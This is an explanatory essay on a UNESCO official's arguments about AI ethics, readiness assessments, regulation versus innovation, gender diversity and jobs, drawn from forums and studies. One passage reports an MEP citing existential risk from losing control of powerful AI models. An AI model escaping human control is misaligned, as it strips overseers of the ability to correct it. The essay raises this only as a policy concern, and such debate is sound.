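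The Global Forum on the Ethics of AI brings governments together to compare their experience. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the earlier hosts as the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Thailand. UNESCO launched the RAM and the EIA at the first forum, in Prague in December 2022. Slovenia hosted the second in 2024.

The third, in Bangkok in June 2025, included a research programme with 36 papers. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* summarises the twelve that won awards, two of which concern UNESCO's tools. Yomna Omran, who works on AI governance at Egypt's communications ministry, presented her country's mix of law and voluntary rules as a model for others, with support from a RAM still in progress. Juan Manuel Martínez García, a Colombian philosopher, argued that developers treat assessments like the EIA as compliance,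 and proposed using them to teach ethics through admirable examples.

Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh in September 2026. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, as saying that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI. Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of the Saudi data and AI authority, wanted countries to share principles but fit their policies to national priorities and culture. Squicciarini had warned in Geneva that developers can use appeals to culture to avoid protecting human rights. It is unclear what the Riyadh forum decided, or what part, if any, she played in the four forums.

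### Do the tools change anything?

Most claims that UNESCO's tools lead to better policy come from people with a stake in the tools. According to Qatar News Agency's *Ahead of Forum Kickoff, UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global* (2026), UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, said before the Riyadh forum that countries were increasingly turning ethical principles into policies and institutions. He may be right, but many governments would have made AI policy in these years without UNESCO. Omran's account of Egypt has the same problem, because the country published its charter for responsible AI in 2023, before its assessment was complete.

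Another obvious objection to the RAM is that governments help to judge themselves. The ministry in charge of AI sits on the national team, and the government has a say in the roadmap. UNESCO partly addresses this by bringing in outside consultants, academics and civil society, and by making the report public. There are also practical reasons to include the government, since the assessors need data that only ministries hold, and a minister is more likely to act on advice that the ministry helped to write. Squicciarini made a similar argument about civil society in Geneva, saying that groups left out of designing a solution can only complain about it afterwards.

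India's report gives some support to both sides. Its criticism of unequal access and weak coordination shows that the ministry's involvement did not prevent all unwelcome findings. The report was gentler on regulation. According to Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India's AI readiness*, those consulted supported the government's principle-based approach and asked for a clearer review of gaps in regulation. The Wire had criticised the same approach three months earlier for relying on voluntary self-regulation, even when the state uses AI in welfare and policing. Commentators can be blunter than people writing a report with a government partner, so the difference does not prove that the ministry softened the text. But UNESCO's summary does not show how strongly some people in India disagreed.

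A second assessment of the same country would be a better test. UNESCO keeps the documents from the first round so that a government can track its progress on the roadmap. An assessor could then check, for example, whether India had carried out the legal review and which laws had changed because of it. But governments would have to request a second assessment, and those that had done little would have the least reason to do so.

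## Her arguments for ethical AI and for regulation

Squicciarini has defended the Recommendation, and regulation in general, mostly in short remarks while chairing panels. The two fullest records of these remarks are automatically generated transcripts. One covers the Geneva session of May 2024, and the other, Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026), covers a panel at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. The software garbled some passages, so quotations from either may not match her exact words.

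### What "ethical" means

In Geneva, Squicciarini said that by "ethical" UNESCO specifically meant respect for human rights, human dignity and fundamental freedoms. She gave the same definition in New Delhi. She argued that because AI crosses borders, the definition has to work wherever people develop or use it. If "my culture says this" were an acceptable answer, a developer could take a harmful system to a place with weaker protection.

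Boris Engelson, a freelance journalist in the Geneva audience, rejected the whole approach. According to Digital Watch, he said that journalists had never agreed on a single ethical question, and that ethics is by nature "a solitary minority position". He said that once ethics becomes a norm, it is only careerism or law, and that UNESCO surely could not say what was true in ethics. Squicciarini replied that he was free to think so, but that by ethics she meant rights, dignity and freedoms, "not a philosophical concept".

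Her answer deals with part of his challenge. Governments have written human rights down in treaties, so an official can check an AI system against them without settling what a good life is. But Engelson was also asking who has the authority to decide, and a definition can't settle that. She could have added that UNESCO did not decide alone, since 193 governments adopted the text. Yuval Shany reports in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* that the UN Human Rights Council later adopted a resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, on 6 October 2026. Such agreement gives her definition political weight, though it would hardly persuade someone who thinks agreement turns ethics into something else.

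A more practical objection is that people can accept the same rights and still disagree about AI. On the New Delhi panel, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, said that nobody would ever align everyone to the same ethical values. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that AI had grown out of a Western tradition that starts from the individual ("I think, therefore I am"). She thought the African Ubuntu tradition, which starts from the community, would have led to a completely different kind of AI.

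None of this refutes Squicciarini if rights are a minimum and countries may differ above it. The Recommendation lists diversity as one of its values. Cases where rights conflict are harder. Two governments might both accept privacy and public safety but disagree about face recognition in railway stations. Her definition gives no way to tell whether such a difference is a legitimate judgement or the cultural excuse she warned about.

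### Ethical and responsible

Squicciarini also wants "ethical" to mean more than "responsible", a difference she explained in Geneva with the example of a T-shirt. A responsible producer, as she used the word, obeys the law of the country where it operates. Because labour laws differ, the producer can move to the country with the weakest ones, employ a ten-year-old to sew, and still be responsible. UNESCO speaks of ethical AI because it wants to "set the bar high" and not settle for the lowest common standard.

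The example depends on a narrow meaning of "responsible" that others, including two of her fellow speakers, do not share. Ricardo Baptista Leite runs HealthAI, which calls itself the global agency for responsible AI in health and puts ethics and equity at the core of its mission. Amanda Leal of the Future Society, a non-profit, said that frameworks for responsible AI often include accountability. She meant that developers should explain how a system works, answer questions about it and involve the people it affects, which is much more than many laws require.

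Bremmers-Carrasco (2025), a doctoral student, distinguishes responsible from ethical AI differently in her summary of a roundtable that Squicciarini chaired for the Rotterdam School of Management. There, responsible AI emphasises technical considerations and ethical AI rests on human rights. She attributes the distinction to the discussion rather than to a particular speaker, so it is unclear whether Squicciarini put it that way herself. "Ethical" means much the same in both versions, but "responsible" means good engineering in this one and obeying the law in the other, so a system could easily be responsible in only one of the two senses.

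The point of the example holds despite the dispute over wording, because a company can obey every law and still do harm. Fadi Daou, the head of the ethics organisation Globethics, supported her on this in Geneva, saying that the worst damage to the environment had been done in compliance with the law. But he added that companies know how to comply because there are rules and procedures for it, while almost nobody knows how to design a product ethically. He also doubted that everyone wanted to learn. He said that senior policymakers he had met in the United States and China wanted to protect their own citizens from foreign AI while helping their own companies to lead, even at the expense of people elsewhere.

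Labelling and correcting the data that developers use to train AI is a closer parallel to the T-shirt factory than any Squicciarini mentioned, because a company can send this work to wherever labour is cheap. Leal said that an assessment should cover what kind of human labour went into the data. In New Delhi an audience member, Rita Soni, asked how to employ such workers responsibly and involve them in design. She said there were around half a million "impact workers", people whom the industry has usually excluded.

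The Recommendation could not directly stop a company from moving such work to the country with the weakest law. It is soft law, so a company that ignores it is not fined or shut out of any market. Governments would first have to write the Recommendation's principles into binding law.

Such laws are most effective when they apply where a product is sold. A ban on importing clothes made by children removes much of the reason to move the factory. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to systems on the EU market even if the developer is based elsewhere. Soft law can prepare for such rules by giving governments common definitions and a text to copy, but the T-shirt case would still require a binding law.

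### Does regulation hold back innovation?

At the New Delhi panel on balancing innovation and ethics, Squicciarini began by disputing that the two conflict. She compared AI with pharmaceuticals, a heavily regulated industry. She said that, to her knowledge, no study had proved that regulation had hindered the industry's innovation, productivity or pay, but added that this "can be my ignorance".

Economists have published evidence of such an effect since the 1970s. The best-known study, Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), examines the 1962 amendments to US drug law, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman used data from earlier years to estimate that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the change. The actual number was about 16. He also found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs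 had fallen, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained.

The result depends heavily on his estimate of what would have happened without the amendments, which critics have attacked. The number of new drugs had been falling since the end of the 1950s, before the amendments. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. A simple count also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

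Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests that much of the US decline had other causes. The remaining difference suggests that US regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, a large effect, though smaller than the one Peltzman estimated.

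Later research supports both sides. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that companies invest less in drugs for cancers where trials take longer to show whether patients survive. The evidence a regulator requires can therefore affect which drugs companies try to develop. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, supports Squicciarini, arguing that doctors and patients cannot easily tell a good drug from a useless one, so without a trusted regulator the maker of a good drug would struggle to earn a return on it. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how many drugs regulation added or prevented.

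Her claim about the literature is therefore mistaken, unless "prove" means a standard that almost no historical study could meet. The industry's high pay would not support the claim either, because an expensive approval process can protect large companies from smaller competitors. She could more defensibly claim that drug regulation slowed some innovation but that the gain in safety and trust justified the slowdown. That would still support regulating AI, but she would have to accept a trade-off. Bremmers-Carrasco repeats the comparison without the hedge, stating that regulation did not hinder pharmaceutical innovation.

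The comparison with drugs has limits. A trial can test a drug because it has a fixed composition and a stated use, but a company can change an AI model every few weeks, and customers use it for purposes that nobody tested. These differences could make approval less informative, or continued checks after release more important.

Tawfik Jelassi, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, spoke next and drew a different distinction. He saw no conflict between innovation and ethics, because people trust ethical systems more and so use them more widely, but he did see one between innovation and regulation. He said creative people need free minds and regulators should not "tie their hands". He had chaired the board of a telecoms operator, where regulation of customers' private data was essential, but he did not want rules that hindered innovation.

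The Recommendation's preamble is closer to his position than to hers. UNESCO writes there that addressing ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation", which is an aim rather than a claim that regulation never slows anything down.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, defended binding rules by pointing to the harm caused by waiting. Europe had let social media spread without regulation, he said, and was now discussing age limits and the labelling of fake videos after some of the consequences had become irreversible. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare, justice and employment, and it bans a few uses outright. He named predictive policing, emotion recognition at work and in places of study, and subliminal manipulation. His argument that some harms are worse than a delay holds even if regulation slows innovation, which makes it a stronger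 defence than the comparison with pharmaceuticals.

### Diverse teams and the gender chapter

Squicciarini argues for diversity partly because she thinks it makes AI better. In Geneva she described AI as a world of mostly white men who program mainly in English. She argued that people from different backgrounds approach a problem differently, so a mixed team notices more and its members can check on each other. In New Delhi, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce said that a voice assistant has to understand many accents, including those of deaf people, and that the most inclusive technology would sell best. Squicciarini welcomed the point, said that inclusion made the systems "superior", and called the idea that it costs too much a common legend.

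UNESCO's *Gender-based resilience* (2024), which Squicciarini wrote with Anna Rita Manca and Garance Sarlat, explains the Recommendation's policy chapter on gender. Under that chapter, governments should reserve public money for gender programmes, put a gender action plan in their digital policies, and act against stereotyping and harassment in AI research. They should also direct public funds to companies and projects that include women, and encourage private investors to do the same.

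The UNESCO network Women4Ethical AI promotes this chapter. Squicciarini (2022) already listed it in May 2022 in a set of slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, and AIwire (2023) covered its launch the following April. According to Media India Group's *UNESCO launches Women4Ethical AI platform*, it began with 17 experts. Gabriela Ramos co-chaired it with Alessandra Sala, who led AI and data science at the image company Shutterstock.

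The network's main published result is a study of AI and gender, presented in Paris on 30 October 2024. IEAI's *UNESCO Women4Ethical AI Conference* lists its subjects as the shortage of women in AI, government policy, and the greater risks that AI poses to women and gender non-conforming people. According to UNESCO's agenda (2024), Squicciarini moderated a conference panel on gender in the readiness assessments. It is unclear whether the network has changed who builds AI.

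*Gender-based resilience* reports that women held 8% of chief executive posts and 30% of board seats at the 100 technology companies it covers, and made up 37% of staff. At seven of the largest, including Google and Nvidia, they held a quarter of technical jobs. The report also gives a figure of 9% for technical work across the 100 companies, but does not make clear whether this is a share of technical staff or of all staff.

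These figures show that women are underrepresented, which is a matter of fairness regardless of its effect on the product. Neither they nor figures on biased products show that mixed teams build better systems. UN Geneva's *AI getting women wrong* (2026) cites a study of 133 AI systems in which 44% showed gender bias, but does not compare the teams that built them. In their report, Squicciarini and her co-authors say that companies with diverse leadership are more likely to outperform others, but this may be because successful companies find it easier to recruit widely.

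Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran a better test in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, an experiment in which about 400 AI engineers wrote programs to predict people's performance in mathematics. Some engineers received biased training data and others received better data. Most of the bias in the predictions came from the data, and programs written by women or members of minorities were no less biased than the rest. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar mistakes, so combining predictions from different groups improved accuracy.

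That supports Squicciarini's remark about people checking on each other, but it gives less support to the broader idea that hiring more women will by itself remove bias against women. A team that wants its voice assistant to understand deaf users needs recordings of deaf users, whoever is on the team, although a deaf colleague might be the first to notice that the recordings are missing.

### Self-regulation and unacceptable uses

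One of Squicciarini's 2022 slides, titled "Downsides of self-regulation", lists human rights violations, privacy, diversity and bias. Others shared this view. Ten months later, Ruttkamp-Bloem (2023), in *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, used a nearly identical slide that added "ethics blue-washing", a term for misleading claims about how ethical a company is. According to a UNESCO publication, the Recommendation marks the end of the "self-regulatory model". The Business Council is slightly at odds with this position. Companies can help design a workable procedure without replacing the regulator, but a company that voluntarily assesses its own products is still regulating itself.

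Squicciarini also asks whether a task needs AI. In Geneva she said that an ordinary algorithm, with no learning, would often do "a perfect job". This follows from the Recommendation's principle of proportionality, which she also applied to energy. Her programming teachers had told her to make code faster but never told her to consider the electricity it used. She worried about schoolchildren generating images for fun without knowing what that consumes.

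Dignum made a similar complaint in New Delhi, comparing generative AI to a hammer in search of nails. Ghosh answered that only rich countries could afford to use it that way. She said countries with few resources had to start from a problem, such as malnutrition or crop yields.

After Benifei described the EU's bans, Squicciarini said that people might be unable or unwilling to decide what AI should do for them, but could "discuss and agree" on what it must not do. She had told Das much the same in 2025. People can probably agree on a few unacceptable uses more easily than on a common goal. She did not say whether such an agreement should become a binding ban like the EU's or a recommendation. She later said that regulations were only one part of a policy framework.

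Benifei then raised military AI and "the existential risks of losing control of very powerful AI models". He acknowledged that the subject was controversial but would not dismiss the renowned scientists who see serious danger in the lack of global rules. Squicciarini replied that she "can't agree more" with the need for a coordinated global approach, then asked Jelassi about the role of information and what it meant to put people at the centre. She did not comment on loss of control, and because she was moderating, her reply is not evidence of her view on it.

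### Jobs and young people

Squicciarini is more optimistic about work. "We shouldn't be frightened of AI — we should be ready," she told Das. She compared AI with electricity and the steam engine but expected it to bring change faster. With a computer and the right training, she said, young people can already solve problems in their own communities, and economic activity follows once AI has met a need. In addition to coding, she thought they needed digital literacy, persistence, and the social and emotional skills she had studied at the OECD.

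This is sensible advice for a student, but it barely covers workers whose jobs disappear. Earlier technologies created new jobs, though often in other places and for other people. Faster change would leave less time to retrain. According to Bremmers-Carrasco, participants at the Rotterdam roundtable worried that AI agents might displace even highly skilled professionals, but also saw that small companies could gain from cheap access to expert knowledge.

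*Gender-based resilience* is more cautious than the interview. Squicciarini and her co-authors warn that AI may widen inequality within and between countries, and that people without the relevant skills face a higher risk of unemployment if they do not retrain. They call for education and digital infrastructure to protect vulnerable groups. A teenager who lacks a computer or a reliable connection cannot follow the advice to be ready.
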